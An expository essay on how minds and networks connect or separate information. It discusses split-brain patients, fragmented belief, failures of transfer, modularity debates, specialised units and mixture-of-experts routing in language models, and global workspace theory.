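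| Show a touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Show a touch on the opposite hand | 10 of 10 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 8 |
| Name an unseen object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Months from surgery to first testing | 70 | 34 | 26 | 6 |

T.J. had only one trial at naming an object in her left hand because she insisted she felt nothing there. Her perfect score for touches on the same hand rules out a loss of feeling.

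B.T. passed every test, and the results for touch are clear. The results for naming objects are less clear, because B.T. counts as normal with four correct answers and N.R. as disconnected with three. Bekir and colleagues also set chance at one in five, which seems too high unless the patients knew which objects to expect. N.R.'s three correct answers may well mean that some information was passing between the halves of the brain.

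Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025), in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, measured *functional connectivity* in patients from the same group. This is how closely activity in one brain region rises and falls with activity in another. A complete cut widely disrupted the usual links between the hemispheres. Patients with some fibres left kept these links, even when only a centimetre of splenium remained. CRC 1451's *Network-level mechanisms underlying adaptation of motor control* (2025), a summary by members of the team, says this remnant is enough for a "physiologically intact" network between the hemispheres.

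However, the two halves of the brain can show matching activity without sharing information. In a Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract, the team notes that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut, even though the patients' behaviour showed a disconnection. The scans therefore support the behavioural results but couldn't replace them.

It is also unclear whether B.T. was ever disconnected, because nobody tested him until almost six years after his operation. Other patients with only the splenium left had selective problems with integration within months of surgery, so his brain may have found new routes. Miller told Fernandez that the scans showed "unusual routing" from front to back, possibly leading to the surviving fibres. Alternatively, the other patients may have kept less tissue than full integration requires. B.T. also had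 far longer to recover than the three people in the comparison. Time alone probably doesn't explain the difference, since patients with complete cuts still can't compare pictures across the midline many years later. Only repeated tests of the same people could show how much it contributes.

The tests require very little information to pass between the hemispheres. You could find out which of five fingers someone had touched by asking at most three yes-or-no questions. A centimetre of corpus callosum must still contain millions of fibres, so it should be able to carry such an answer. It is more surprising that the answer can reach those fibres from areas they weren't thought to serve. A harder task, such as comparing two detailed scenes quickly, might still expose a deficit in B.T. Bekir and colleagues say their tests may have missed whatever the front of the corpus callosum does.

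Integration seems to depend less on the number of connecting fibres than on whether the relevant information can reach them. In a Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025) abstract, researchers simulated a cut in healthy people's brain networks and concluded that the routes below the cortex can't sustain widespread exchange between the hemispheres. Those routes are enough for finding a light but apparently not for naming a spoon. A small part of the corpus callosum may be enough for both, at least after years of adjustment.

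### One subject or two

The experiments in Fernandez's article measured which information could guide speech and each hand. This is evidence about access consciousness, which is narrower than the article's headline claim that minimal connections "can unify consciousness". Most of the results are compatible with a patient having either one point of view or two. There might be two subjects who coordinate well, or one whose experience doesn't fit together. De Haan and colleagues compare the second possibility to watching a film with the sound out of sync.

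Volz and colleagues favour the view that split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness. They cite an experiment in which patients could remember two separate visual sequences, one on each side, but healthy people could not. In another, patients found a target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the two sides, while healthy people were no faster. These results show that the hemispheres can work independently, but that doesn't require two conscious subjects. When healthy people follow moving objects on both sides of a screen, each hemisphere tracks its own side, yet people still seem to experience all the objects together.

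Even a conversation between the hemispheres can be interpreted as involving either two minds or one. Donald and Valerie MacKay showed a digit in the left visual field of a patient known as Joe and had him guess it aloud. After each guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the number was higher or lower, until he said the right one. This looks like two people playing a game, but it could also be one person who knows the number and can't find the word for it.

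Theories of consciousness disagree about whether these patients have one conscious subject or two. Integrated information theory holds that a conscious subject exists wherever information is most integrated, which after the operation is within each hemisphere. Global workspace theory also seems to imply two subjects, while recurrent processing theory allows a single mind to have experiences that it can't combine. Some philosophers reject the choice between one and two, and suggest that two subjects might share some of their experiences.

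De Haan, Pinto, Volz, Corballis and their colleagues agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether a split-brain patient is one subject or two. They propose asking a patient to choose freely among four options and to signal the choice by imagining something, such as an activity, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. If the hemispheres regularly chose differently, it would be hard to maintain that there was only one subject. Matching choices would be harder to interpret, because two subjects with the same memories and habits might often choose alike.

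## Beliefs and skills that fail to connect

People whose hemispheres are fully connected also keep apart things they know. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled once believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. The first two beliefs imply that the street and the railway differ in direction by at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true.

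### Two maps of Princeton

Philosophers often represent what a person believes as the set of possible situations that the person hasn't ruled out. No possible situation fits all three of Lewis's beliefs, so his set would be empty. Using degrees of confidence doesn't solve the problem, because at most two of the three statements can be true together. A coherent person's probabilities for them therefore add up to no more than 2, so that person couldn't be more than two-thirds confident of every one. A list of sentences could contain all three, but in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, and Lewis didn't believe every statement.

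Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, argues that modelling someone's beliefs as a single inconsistent store gets their behaviour wrong, even if we restrict what follows from it. In his example, Lewis points north at right angles to the street when he is on Nassau Street, and along the track when he is on the train. In each place he acts sensibly on a consistent map, but the two maps disagree. He never acts as if he thinks Princeton has an impossible geometry, and it's hard to say what acting that way would involve.

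Lewis's explanation was that his beliefs had been split into overlapping fragments. In one, the street and the railway both ran east-west, and in the other, both ran north-south. The belief that they were parallel belonged to both fragments. He used different fragments in different situations and didn't reason from both at once, so he never believed all three statements as a single claim. Once the fragments came together, he decided that both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

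A list of someone's fragments doesn't include when they use each one. Someone with the same two maps as Lewis could use them the other way round, and would get lost in different places. Matching fragments to places and times isn't enough either. Egan adapts an example from Robert Stalnaker, another early defender of fragmentation, in which a student plays shrewd chess while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their games. Two bodies of belief guide him at the same moment, one for moving pieces and one for talking about them.

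### Information tied to a task

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) describe a person with a table. Each row pairs a type of situation in which the person has to answer or act with the information available to them there. They compare this to a phone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized copies sorted by number instead of name. These contained the same listings as the ordinary book, but a hacker could use them to quickly find out who was at a given number.

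Human memory has the same feature. Ask yourself whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people have to search for a while, although they have known all along how to spell "dreamt". Elga and Rayo's other cases include these:

| Person | Can use the information to | Cannot use it to |
|---|---|---|
| Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden | Give her flat number when he hears her name | Give her name when he hears the flat number |
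| A cyclist | Turn right, which usually begins with steering left | Explain how to turn; most cyclists describe the opposite |
| D.F., the patient with carbon monoxide poisoning | Post a card through a tilted slot | Match the slot's angle with a card held away from it |

Some language models share Jack's one-way recall. If we simply said that Jack believes his neighbour is called Beatrice Ogden, we would expect him to be able to answer both questions, and if we denied it, we would expect him to be able to answer neither.

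The table represents D.F.'s brain damage and Jack's poor memory for names in the same way. Elga and Rayo intend this, and say that the rows need not correspond to parts of a mind and that two creatures with quite different brains could have the same table. So a table can accurately describe what someone fails to connect without being evidence of a compartment.

### Whether fragments explain anything

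Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only restates the puzzle. Suppose we predict that someone will act on a belief whenever the fragment containing it is active. If "active" means only that the beliefs in the fragment are guiding the person's behaviour, the prediction is that people will act on a belief when they are acting on it. We could find out what brings each belief into use, such as a reminder or recent practice, but then those facts would explain the behaviour and we would no longer need the fragments.

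Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to any division psychologists have found. Knowledge about animals may have its own memory system, but a picture of an octopus can remind you of facts about octopuses without reminding you of facts about spiders. If someone's beliefs about octopuses contradicted their beliefs about spiders, the boundary between fragments would have to fall within that one system. He adds that fragmentation counts too many claims as beliefs. If you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may talk as if the tooth were gold to keep the conversation going, even though I know it isn't. I would be acting on the claim in some circumstances, so the theory would count it as one of my beliefs.

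Elga and Rayo accept that a table with a separate row for every occasion is trivial, and ask for rows that are narrow enough to fit the person's behaviour but broad enough to show a pattern. Jack's table has only two relevant rows, but they predict what he would do in many situations nobody has observed, such as whether he could redirect a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden or greet her by name through her door. Elga and Rayo answer the gold tooth case by saying that someone has a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour people expect from a believer, and that going along with a claim for one conversation is far from enough. These replies defend the table as a description, but they don't answer Norby's doubt that fragments are psychologically real, because Elga and Rayo don't claim that they are.

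Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021) propose in *The Fragmentation of Belief* that the mind stores information in separate structures, or fragments, which it opens one at a time and labels mainly by where the person learned the information. The mind automatically removes contradictions within a fragment but not between fragments, and new evidence normally changes only the open fragment. Experiments could refute this theory, which answers the charge of triviality but means the theory needs evidence to support it.

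### The fortress and the tumour

The best-known experiments on failure to connect use a problem devised by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor must destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour will also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays will harm neither. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one student in ten thinks of this unaided.

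Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980) gave students a story with the same solution as the tumour problem. A general wants to capture a fortress, but a large force would set off the mines on the roads to it. He divides his army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. In one experiment, students memorised this story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tackled the tumour problem. Only 20 per cent thought of using converging rays, compared with 92 per cent of students who were also told that one of the stories would help.

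The hint didn't specify which story to use or how to use it. The students had stored the story and could apply it, but without the hint most of them didn't realise it was relevant. They had also learned it in the same session, shortly before they needed it. This is hard to explain if the mind stores information by place, though a defender of that theory could say that a change of topic had started a new fragment. Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that students who first compared two stories of this kind were more likely to solve the problem without a hint. Comparing the stories probably drew their attention to the common pattern, and the tumour problem could then remind them of that pattern more easily than of a story about a general.

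### Sums on the street and on paper

Skills learned in one setting can be hard to use in another. Terezinha Carraher, David Carraher and Analúcia Schliemann (1985) studied five children aged 9 to 15 who sold goods on the streets of Recife in Brazil. Posing as customers, the researchers asked 63 questions about prices and change, and the children got 98 per cent right. The researchers later gave each child a formal pencil-and-paper test based on sums the child had already solved. The children got 74 per cent right when the sums were word problems, but only 37 per cent when they were bare arithmetic.

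One child seller worked out the price of four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from the price of three, 105, and adding 30 and then 5 to reach 140. On paper, the same child multiplied 35 by 4 and got 200. The child multiplied 5 by 4 to get 20, wrote 0 and carried 2, but then added the 2 to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of afterwards.

The two settings prompted the child to use different methods, one reliable and one half-learned, and the child did not use the reliable one to check the other. The wrong answer therefore didn't come from a failure of retrieval. A 1987 follow-up by the same researchers supports this. It found that children did much better when they calculated aloud than in writing, and that this difference in method largely explained why the setting mattered.

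The earlier study had only five children, but a much larger one found the same gap. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Elizabeth Spelke and colleagues reported in 2025 on 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all handled complicated sums at work, but they couldn't solve equally hard or easier ones in the abstract form used in schools. The researchers also tested 471 pupils at nearby schools who had never worked in a market. These pupils did better on simple abstract sums, but only 1 per cent solved a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. This looks like a double dissociation, although the pupils may never have learned the market methods, in which case they had nothing to transfer.

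### Old theories that survive new ones

Other experiments suggest that people keep a childhood theory after learning the scientific one that contradicts it. Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 university students to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including astronomy, genetics, fractions and heat. Intuition and science agree on some statements, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and conflict on others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", which is true but goes against what a child sees in the sky. In all ten subjects, students were slower and less accurate when intuition and science conflicted.

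Expertise doesn't remove the effect entirely. Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill reported in 2009 that biology professors took longer to classify plants than animals as living things.

The delay suggests that the old and new theories both affect the same judgement and compete. If this were fragmentation, with each theory in its own compartment, a question about astronomy would draw on only the scientific theory, and the childhood theory should not slow the answer. Lewis's maps, for example, caused him no trouble while he used only one at a time. These students had connected the two theories, at least to that extent, but had either failed to get rid of the old one or learned to override it without erasing it.

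### Compartments or ordinary retrieval

Bendaña and Mandelbaum collect further evidence, but most of it has a simpler explanation. In an experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read thirteen reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth mentioned paint and gas cylinders in the room where the fire began, and the sixth said there had been no such materials there. Ninety per cent of those who saw the correction still referred to the dangerous materials later, for example by blaming "burning paint" for the fumes, although nearly all remembered the correction when asked. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that the mind had stored the report and the correction in different fragments. But the correction left the fire unexplained, and questions about fumes prompt people to supply a cause. Johnson and Seifert found that people relied less on the false report when the correction came with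 another cause.

In another experiment, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess, especially when three weeks separated them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum take this to show that the guesses came from different fragments. Vul and Pashler's explanation is that people draw each guess from a range of answers they find plausible, which they could do equally well with a single store.

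Bendaña and Mandelbaum concede part of the difficulty in a footnote. They see no important difference between a person with two stores who can use only one at a time and a person with one store who can search only half of it. They also say they have no idea how to tell whether a failure comes from poor organisation or poor search.

Checking whether a hint helps is one way to tell some of these failures apart. No hint dispels the Müller-Lyer illusion, and none would have helped D.F. match the slot's angle. These failures persist even when the person knows exactly what is relevant, as one would expect of a real barrier. Gick and Holyoak's students, by contrast, needed only a one-sentence hint. Their results are therefore good evidence against encapsulation, but not against Lewis's looser fragments, which can connect when something prompts them.

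One could test whether beliefs are stored in separate fragments by teaching people pairs of contradictory statements, some in a single setting and others split across two, and making sure they could recall every statement equally well. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory predicts that people will notice more of the contradictions they learned in a single setting. If only retrieval matters, people should notice a contradiction whenever both statements come to mind, regardless of where they learned them. Until someone finds such a difference, ordinary limits on retrieval are the better explanation of most failures to transfer, because they are already needed to explain other findings about memory.

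Even when storage and retrieval work, people can fail to use what they know because they haven't worked out what follows from it. Wolfgang Schwarz (2004) gives the example of a chess player who misses the better move. The position and the rules together settle which move is better, and the player has both in mind, so separate compartments can't explain the mistake. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, try to include such cases in a theory of fragmented decision-making, in which further obvious pieces of logical information become available as a person's attention shifts. That may be a good model of thinking, but it stretches the word "fragment" to cover a step in a calculation. Habit can also be the cause. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, retells a story about the philosopher Tamar Gendler, who left her wallet at home, borrowed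 some money, and then looked for the wallet to put it in. She had not forgotten for long, and perhaps a routine briefly guided her hands despite what she knew.

### What separation costs and what it protects

In a 2010 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, Anna Salamon suggested that much compartmentalisation of belief is accidental. A mind holds too many beliefs to revise every one after each piece of evidence, so it has to guess which ones are affected and often misses some. Someone who is sure that ghosts don't exist may still be frightened in a supposedly haunted house. Other compartments, she thought, persist because they are rewarding. A person who enjoys feeling important will learn to avoid evidence that they aren't. Salamon argued that compartmentalisation makes people worse at reaching their goals as well as at forming accurate beliefs, because what they know about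 a goal doesn't affect what they do. She also argued that many techniques for thinking better work by connecting the compartments.

Selective access also saves effort. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore doesn't need to recall everything they know about the streets of New Brunswick. But selective access causes problems when the mind selects the wrong information.

Some writers defend compartments as protection against bad arguments. Phil Goetz argued on LessWrong in 2009 that people who grow up with a religion usually learn which of its teachings not to act on, while converts and unusually logical believers may follow them all. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander wrote in 2013 that he had read books of fringe ancient history and found each one convincing, then found the rebuttals equally convincing. He concluded that his sense of being convinced was worthless in this subject. If only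 one in twenty of the arguments that persuade someone to do something drastic is sound, a person who always acts on them will usually be wrong.

Egan argues more generally that fragmentation can limit the harm from beliefs people form by unreliable means they can't switch off, because a belief confined to one fragment can mislead fewer inferences and actions. Suppose the evidence supports a claim, but an unreliable process has convinced someone that it is false. They might reject the claim throughout if they had a single store of beliefs, but might still get it right some of the time if their beliefs were fragmented. Johnston also thinks that a mind can work well with inconsistent beliefs, and that forcing them all to agree may do more harm than good.

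But the habit that stops someone from giving their savings to a cult can also stop a smoker from acting on sound evidence about cancer. Alexander's caution differs from compartmentalisation because it required him to connect several things he knew. He had compared the arguments, noticed that he couldn't tell good ones from bad, and used that knowledge to decide how much to trust them. A person can take a startling conclusion seriously and still wait a month, or ask a sceptical friend, before acting on it.

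## Why specialised parts form in brains and trained networks

Researchers disagree about where the brain's separate parts come from. Some think natural selection built many parts, each for a particular problem. Others think most of the cortex learns in the same way, and that its regions come to differ because they receive different information. Researchers can partly test these views by training an artificial network with no built-in divisions and seeing whether any develop.

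### The case for massive modularity

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that the mind is a large collection of specialised circuits, each of which evolved to solve a problem that our hunter-gatherer ancestors faced repeatedly. They say these circuits handle reasoning and choice as well as perception. One of their arguments, taken from engineering, is that different problems need different tools. A saw is no good for turning screws, and the circuits a woman uses to choose food would be no good for choosing a mate.

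Cosmides and Tooby's other main argument is that a learner with only the rules of logic and probability would face too many possible hypotheses, because rules general enough to apply to any subject contain no information about any particular one. They think evolved circuits come with "crib sheets", or built-in assumptions about their subject. Babies less than ten minutes old, for example, turn towards face-like patterns but not scrambled versions of them. Assumptions that help with one subject can mislead in another. For instance, assuming that something has desires is useful for understanding people but not rocks.

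In a later chapter, *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, Cosmides and Tooby credit William James with the idea that humans are more flexible than other animals because they have more instincts. A mind that can link a larger number of specialised circuits can solve more kinds of problem. Cosmides and Tooby accept that some circuits must integrate the output of the rest, so their theory is not an argument against a unifying architecture.

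The best-known evidence comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over E and 7, but usually fewer than a quarter of people choose those two. Most people get it right when the cards describe four customers in a bar and the rule is that beer drinkers must be adults. In 1989 Cosmides reported that people also did well with unfamiliar rules about who had earned a benefit, such as one allowing only tattooed men to eat cassava root. She concluded that people have a module for detecting cheats.

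Fodor and others objected that the tasks differ in logic as well as in subject. The rule about vowels may be true or false, while the rule about beer tells people what to do, so people naturally look for those who break it. Evidence from brain damage doesn't provide much support for the module either, because people who reason badly about social exchange have other social impairments too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

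Carruthers argued more generally that complex organisms evolve a little at a time, which is possible only if selection can alter each part without disturbing the others. Woodward and Cowie reply that many traits can't change separately. An animal's number of lungs, for instance, is tied to the development of its left-right symmetry. One brain area also seems able to grow only so far without others growing too. *Structural flaws* (2008) adds that modular design isn't necessarily best, and that even if it were, this wouldn't show that it had evolved.

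Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, examines the arguments from engineering and knowledge for separate specialised processors. He proposes an alternative, the "library model", in which a single general-purpose processor could consult a store of specialised information on faces, food or physics. This is a serious difficulty for Cosmides and Tooby, because the argument about knowledge shows at most that a mind needs specialised information, and one processor could use that information as well as many could.

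### What sends a problem to the right module

Fodor thought that a mind made only of modules could not work. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* illustrates Fodor's argument with a mind that has two modules, one for triangles and one for squares. Something has to send each shape to the right module. If a single mechanism sorts both shapes, it is less specialised than the modules, so the mind isn't modular throughout. If each module has its own sorter, something must decide what goes to which sorter, and the problem recurs.

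The senses might be enough to sort triangles from squares, since the eye can detect the difference. But no visible feature marks both haggling over a car and returning a favour as social exchanges. A cheat-detecting module therefore needs some mechanism to recognise such situations from subtle cues, and Fodor doubted that an encapsulated system could do that reliably.

Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, suggested how mental modules could get the right inputs without a separate system to sort them. An enzyme in a cell meets many molecules and acts only on those that fit it, so nothing has to deliver the right ones to it. Similarly, perceptual systems could put their results in a shared pool, where each module would act only on those that matched its template.

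This stops the regress, but a cheat-detecting module would need a template that fits social exchanges and little else, so the difficult inference would still have to happen somewhere. *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes* (2014) argues that the model avoids the regress only with a serious drawback. Collins (2004), in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, thinks Fodor's argument doesn't prove that massive modularity is incoherent but does raise a practical problem for every theory. I think he is right, since even a general-purpose reasoner has to recognise haggling as an exchange before it can use what it knows about exchanges.

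Modules could also compete for limited mental resources. *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) gives the example of seeing a wet street in the morning and inferring that it has rained. You don't draw that conclusion if you remember that today is the first of the month, when the street is washed. Sperber suggests that no supervisor has to choose between these lines of thought, because the more noticeable information is more likely to get the resources it needs. He concedes that his proposal is vague.

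Clarke points out that Cosmides and Tooby never claimed that the mind consists only of modules. Carruthers doesn't claim this either in *Moderately massive modularity*, where he argues that language combines the other modules' outputs. Barrett's pool would be a unifying architecture, since it would serve all the modules. So even strongly modular theories tend to include something that connects the modules.

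### One learning method for the whole cortex

In the 1970s the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cortex consists of one small unit, a column of neurons running through its thickness, repeated many times. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, describe these columns as generalists that become specialists through the inputs they receive. On this view, the same kind of learning produces an adult brain's separate regions for faces and sounds.

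Researchers still dispute how alike the columns are, and whether a column does any particular job. In artificial networks, however, identical modules can specialise. Kvalsund and Lepperød review networks made of copies of one module, all with the same weights. The copies take on different roles because they receive different inputs, and some switch roles when researchers swap the inputs.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur tried something similar in living animals. In one hemisphere of newborn ferrets, they made nerve fibres from the eye grow into the part of the brain that normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. They then trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light, using lights that only the normal hemisphere could detect. When a light appeared on the other side, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They still did so after the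 researchers destroyed the usual visual relay in the rewired hemisphere, but not after the researchers also destroyed the auditory cortex there.

The ferret results, published in 2000, show that auditory cortex can support vision if it receives visual signals early enough. A companion study found that the rewired auditory cortex had developed cells tuned to the angle of lines, as visual cortex does, although their layout was less orderly. But the rewired ferrets saw fine detail less well than normal ferrets, so the two areas aren't fully interchangeable. We also can't infer much from the experiment about adults, or about whether planning and language could develop in any part of the cortex. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that many supposed cases of brain reorganisation involve greater use of abilities a region already had.

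Reading is a particular problem for the view that specialised brain regions evolved for their present jobs. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and for most of that time few people could read. Yet people who learn to read develop a small region that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place on the left side of the brain. That region can't have evolved for reading, though existing connections to visual and language areas probably help determine where it forms.

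Even the brain's face regions seem to need experience of faces to develop. Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face regions, although they did develop regions that responded to hands. The newborns who turned towards face-like patterns may therefore have an inherited bias that gives them plenty of practice with faces, and the specialised region may develop through that practice.

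### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon gave a simple argument in 1962 for why complex systems tend to have separable parts. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of 1,000 parts, and both often stop to answer the telephone. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only the unit he is working on.

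Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece. Tempus has to add 1,000 in a row without one, and the chance of this is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Hora has to complete 111 units for each watch, but finishes about 90 per cent of them at the first attempt. The average number of additions it takes to complete a unit of *n* pieces is:

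(0.99⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ 0.01

This comes to about 2.3 million for each of Tempus's watches and 1,170 for each of Hora's (about 10.6 per unit), so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long. Simon estimated 4,000 times because his shortcut in effect counted only five pieces for each of Hora's attempts, when most attempts use all ten.

Separable parts may help organisms in a related way, although organisms don't fall apart when evolution is interrupted. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a harmful mutation is less likely to be fatal if it affects only one module, and a useful one is less likely to cause harm elsewhere. This is a reason to expect separable parts, but not encapsulated ones. Hora's units, for example, hold together on their own but all affect each other in the finished watch.

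### Measuring and evolving modules

To study how modules arise, researchers need a measure of how modular a network is. The usual one is *Q*, which Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the share of links that fall inside groups with the share one would expect if the same links were joined at random:

Q = the sum, over all groups, of (links inside the group ÷ all links) − (link ends in the group ÷ all link ends)²

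A network of two triangles joined by one link has seven links and so fourteen link ends. Each triangle contains three links and seven link ends, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18. With each triangle as its own group, Q for the whole network is about 0.36. Q falls to 0.12 if we move the node at one end of the joining link into the other triangle's group, and to 0 if we put everything in one group. Researchers usually look for the grouping that gives the highest Q.

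Q measures how a network's wiring is grouped, not what the groups do. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson used it in 2013 to study networks that evolved in a computer simulation. Each network received eight pixels as input and had to detect whether a target pattern appeared on both the left and the right. When only performance counted, the networks ended with a typical Q of 0.18. When each connection also carried a small penalty, Q rose to 0.42, and many networks developed separate parts for the left and right sides. These networks also adapted faster when the task changed.

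Brains may have become modular partly because connections take up space and use energy. That wouldn't require selection for modularity itself. Modules also formed in simulations, reviewed by Salatiello, where the overall goal changed repeatedly but its sub-problems stayed the same.

### Divisions that appear in training

Ordinary training can also produce specialised parts when it doesn't penalise connections. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained one network of 256 units on 20 tasks from animal research, such as remembering a direction or responding in the opposite direction to a signal. Groups of units came to specialise in particular sets of tasks. When the researchers disabled the group that was active in the "opposite direction" tasks, performance fell sharply on those tasks but only a little on most others. The groups corresponded to operations that several tasks shared,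 so each task didn't need its own group. Far fewer groups appeared when the units used a different rule to turn their input into output.

In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues reported a division that more closely resembles one in the human brain. They trained a single image network to recognise both faces and objects, and it did about as well as separate networks trained on each. Removing the units that mattered most for faces damaged face recognition much more than object recognition, and removing those that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. The researchers had not designed the network to separate the two tasks. Other categories, such as food and cars, separated to varying degrees. A face system can therefore arise from the demands of the task, although this doesn't establish that the human one did.

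Specialised units also appear in current language models, which are far larger than these networks. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) looked for them with a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in people. They compared how active units in 18 models were when processing sentences and lists of nonsense words. Disabling the units that responded more to sentences badly damaged the models' language, while disabling the same number of random units did not. Similar searches found units specialised for reasoning or social understanding in some models but not in others.

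Some specialised parts of language models have no obvious human counterpart. Salatiello's examples of modules that emerge in training include *induction heads*, which help a model continue a pattern. They look for an earlier place in the text where the current word or symbol appeared, then make whatever followed it more likely to come next.

### What the experts in a language model do

Many recent language models have a kind of division built in. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, called experts. The model processes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a small component called the router scores all the experts, and only those with the highest scores do any work. If it picks two, the layer's output is:

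output = weight A × result of expert A + weight B × result of expert B

Training sets the weights of both the router and the experts. The main purpose of this design is to save computation, since a model can have many weights but use only some of them for each token.

The experts in a mixture-of-experts network often don't specialise in subjects such as biology or law. Mistral's Mixtral, released in 2023, has eight experts in each layer and uses two per token. Its developers found that it sent papers on mathematics, biology and philosophy to much the same experts. The clearest patterns in its choice of experts were in syntax, such as the indentation in computer code.

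Later results are more mixed. Matthew Olson and colleagues (2025) tested the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on words with more than one meaning and found that its choice of experts depended more on the intended meaning than Mixtral's did. Lucas Bandarkar and colleagues (2025) found that several models used different experts for different languages in their early and late layers, but much the same experts for all languages in the middle layers. When they steered the middle layers towards experts that were active for the same task in English, performance in other languages improved slightly.

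The training method also affects these divisions. Developers usually penalise a router that overuses a few experts, because the others would then learn little. Zihan Qiu and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual penalty balances the load over only a few passages at a time, so a passage of computer code has to be spread across all the experts and none can specialise in code. When they balanced the load over a much larger and more varied batch of text, the experts specialised more by subject and the models performed better.

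The router handles every token, whatever the subject, so it is the sort of general mechanism that Fodor said a modular system would need. It can still be very simple because it reads the residual stream after earlier layers have done much of the interpretation. The experts are separate processors, but they are not encapsulated modules because they share that stream.

An engineered system may therefore acquire compartments that nobody planned, and their boundaries need not match human ones. In further work in 2025, AlKhamissi and colleagues built a model whose experts correspond to human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. They first had to train each expert on examples chosen for its intended job to get that division. Mixtral's experts were trained without such guidance, so deleting one to remove the model's knowledge of biology might do more damage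 to its handling of Python code.

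## Sharing information through a global workspace in the brain

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model can use each other's results because they all read from one stream and add to it. The best-known theory of how parts of the brain share information also relies on a common store, but that store holds very little at a time. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988 and called the store a *global workspace*. Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) traces the idea to the "blackboard" in early artificial intelligence systems, where independent programs left information for each other. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, later joined by the neurologist Lionel Naccache, developed Baars's theory into one about particular neurons, called global neuronal workspace theory.

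### From many processes to one message

Suppose you are reading in the living room when a pan starts to burn in the kitchen. While you follow the story, other parts of your brain process sounds, smells and your posture at the same time, mostly without your noticing. Their results compete to enter the workspace, and a signal has an advantage if it is strong or matters to what you are doing. If the smell enters the workspace, the workspace amplifies it, keeps it active for a while and *broadcasts* it, making it available to many other processes at once. The processes behind memory, speech and movement can then use it, so you can remember that you left the stove on, warn the other people in the house and walk to the kitchen.

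Connecting 100 processes directly to each other would take 9,900 one-way links (100 × 99), but connecting each of them to and from a shared workspace takes only 200. The processes still need some common format, because a process can't use a message it can't read. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, a commentary on a language model, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) argue that the workspace evolved so that specialised processes could combine in new ways for new tasks. If they are right, the brain has a unifying architecture in the full sense, because the workspace serves many parts and works for combinations that nobody planned.

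Broadcasting might also help with Fodor's worry about what sends a problem to the right module. Information about a smell of burning, for example, reaches every process, and any that can use it can respond, so nothing has to work out in advance where to send it. But a process still has to recognise that a message is relevant to it, so broadcasting a problem to memory can fail to retrieve the right answer. Gick and Holyoak's students were thinking about the tumour and had the fortress story in memory, yet most of them didn't connect the two without a hint.

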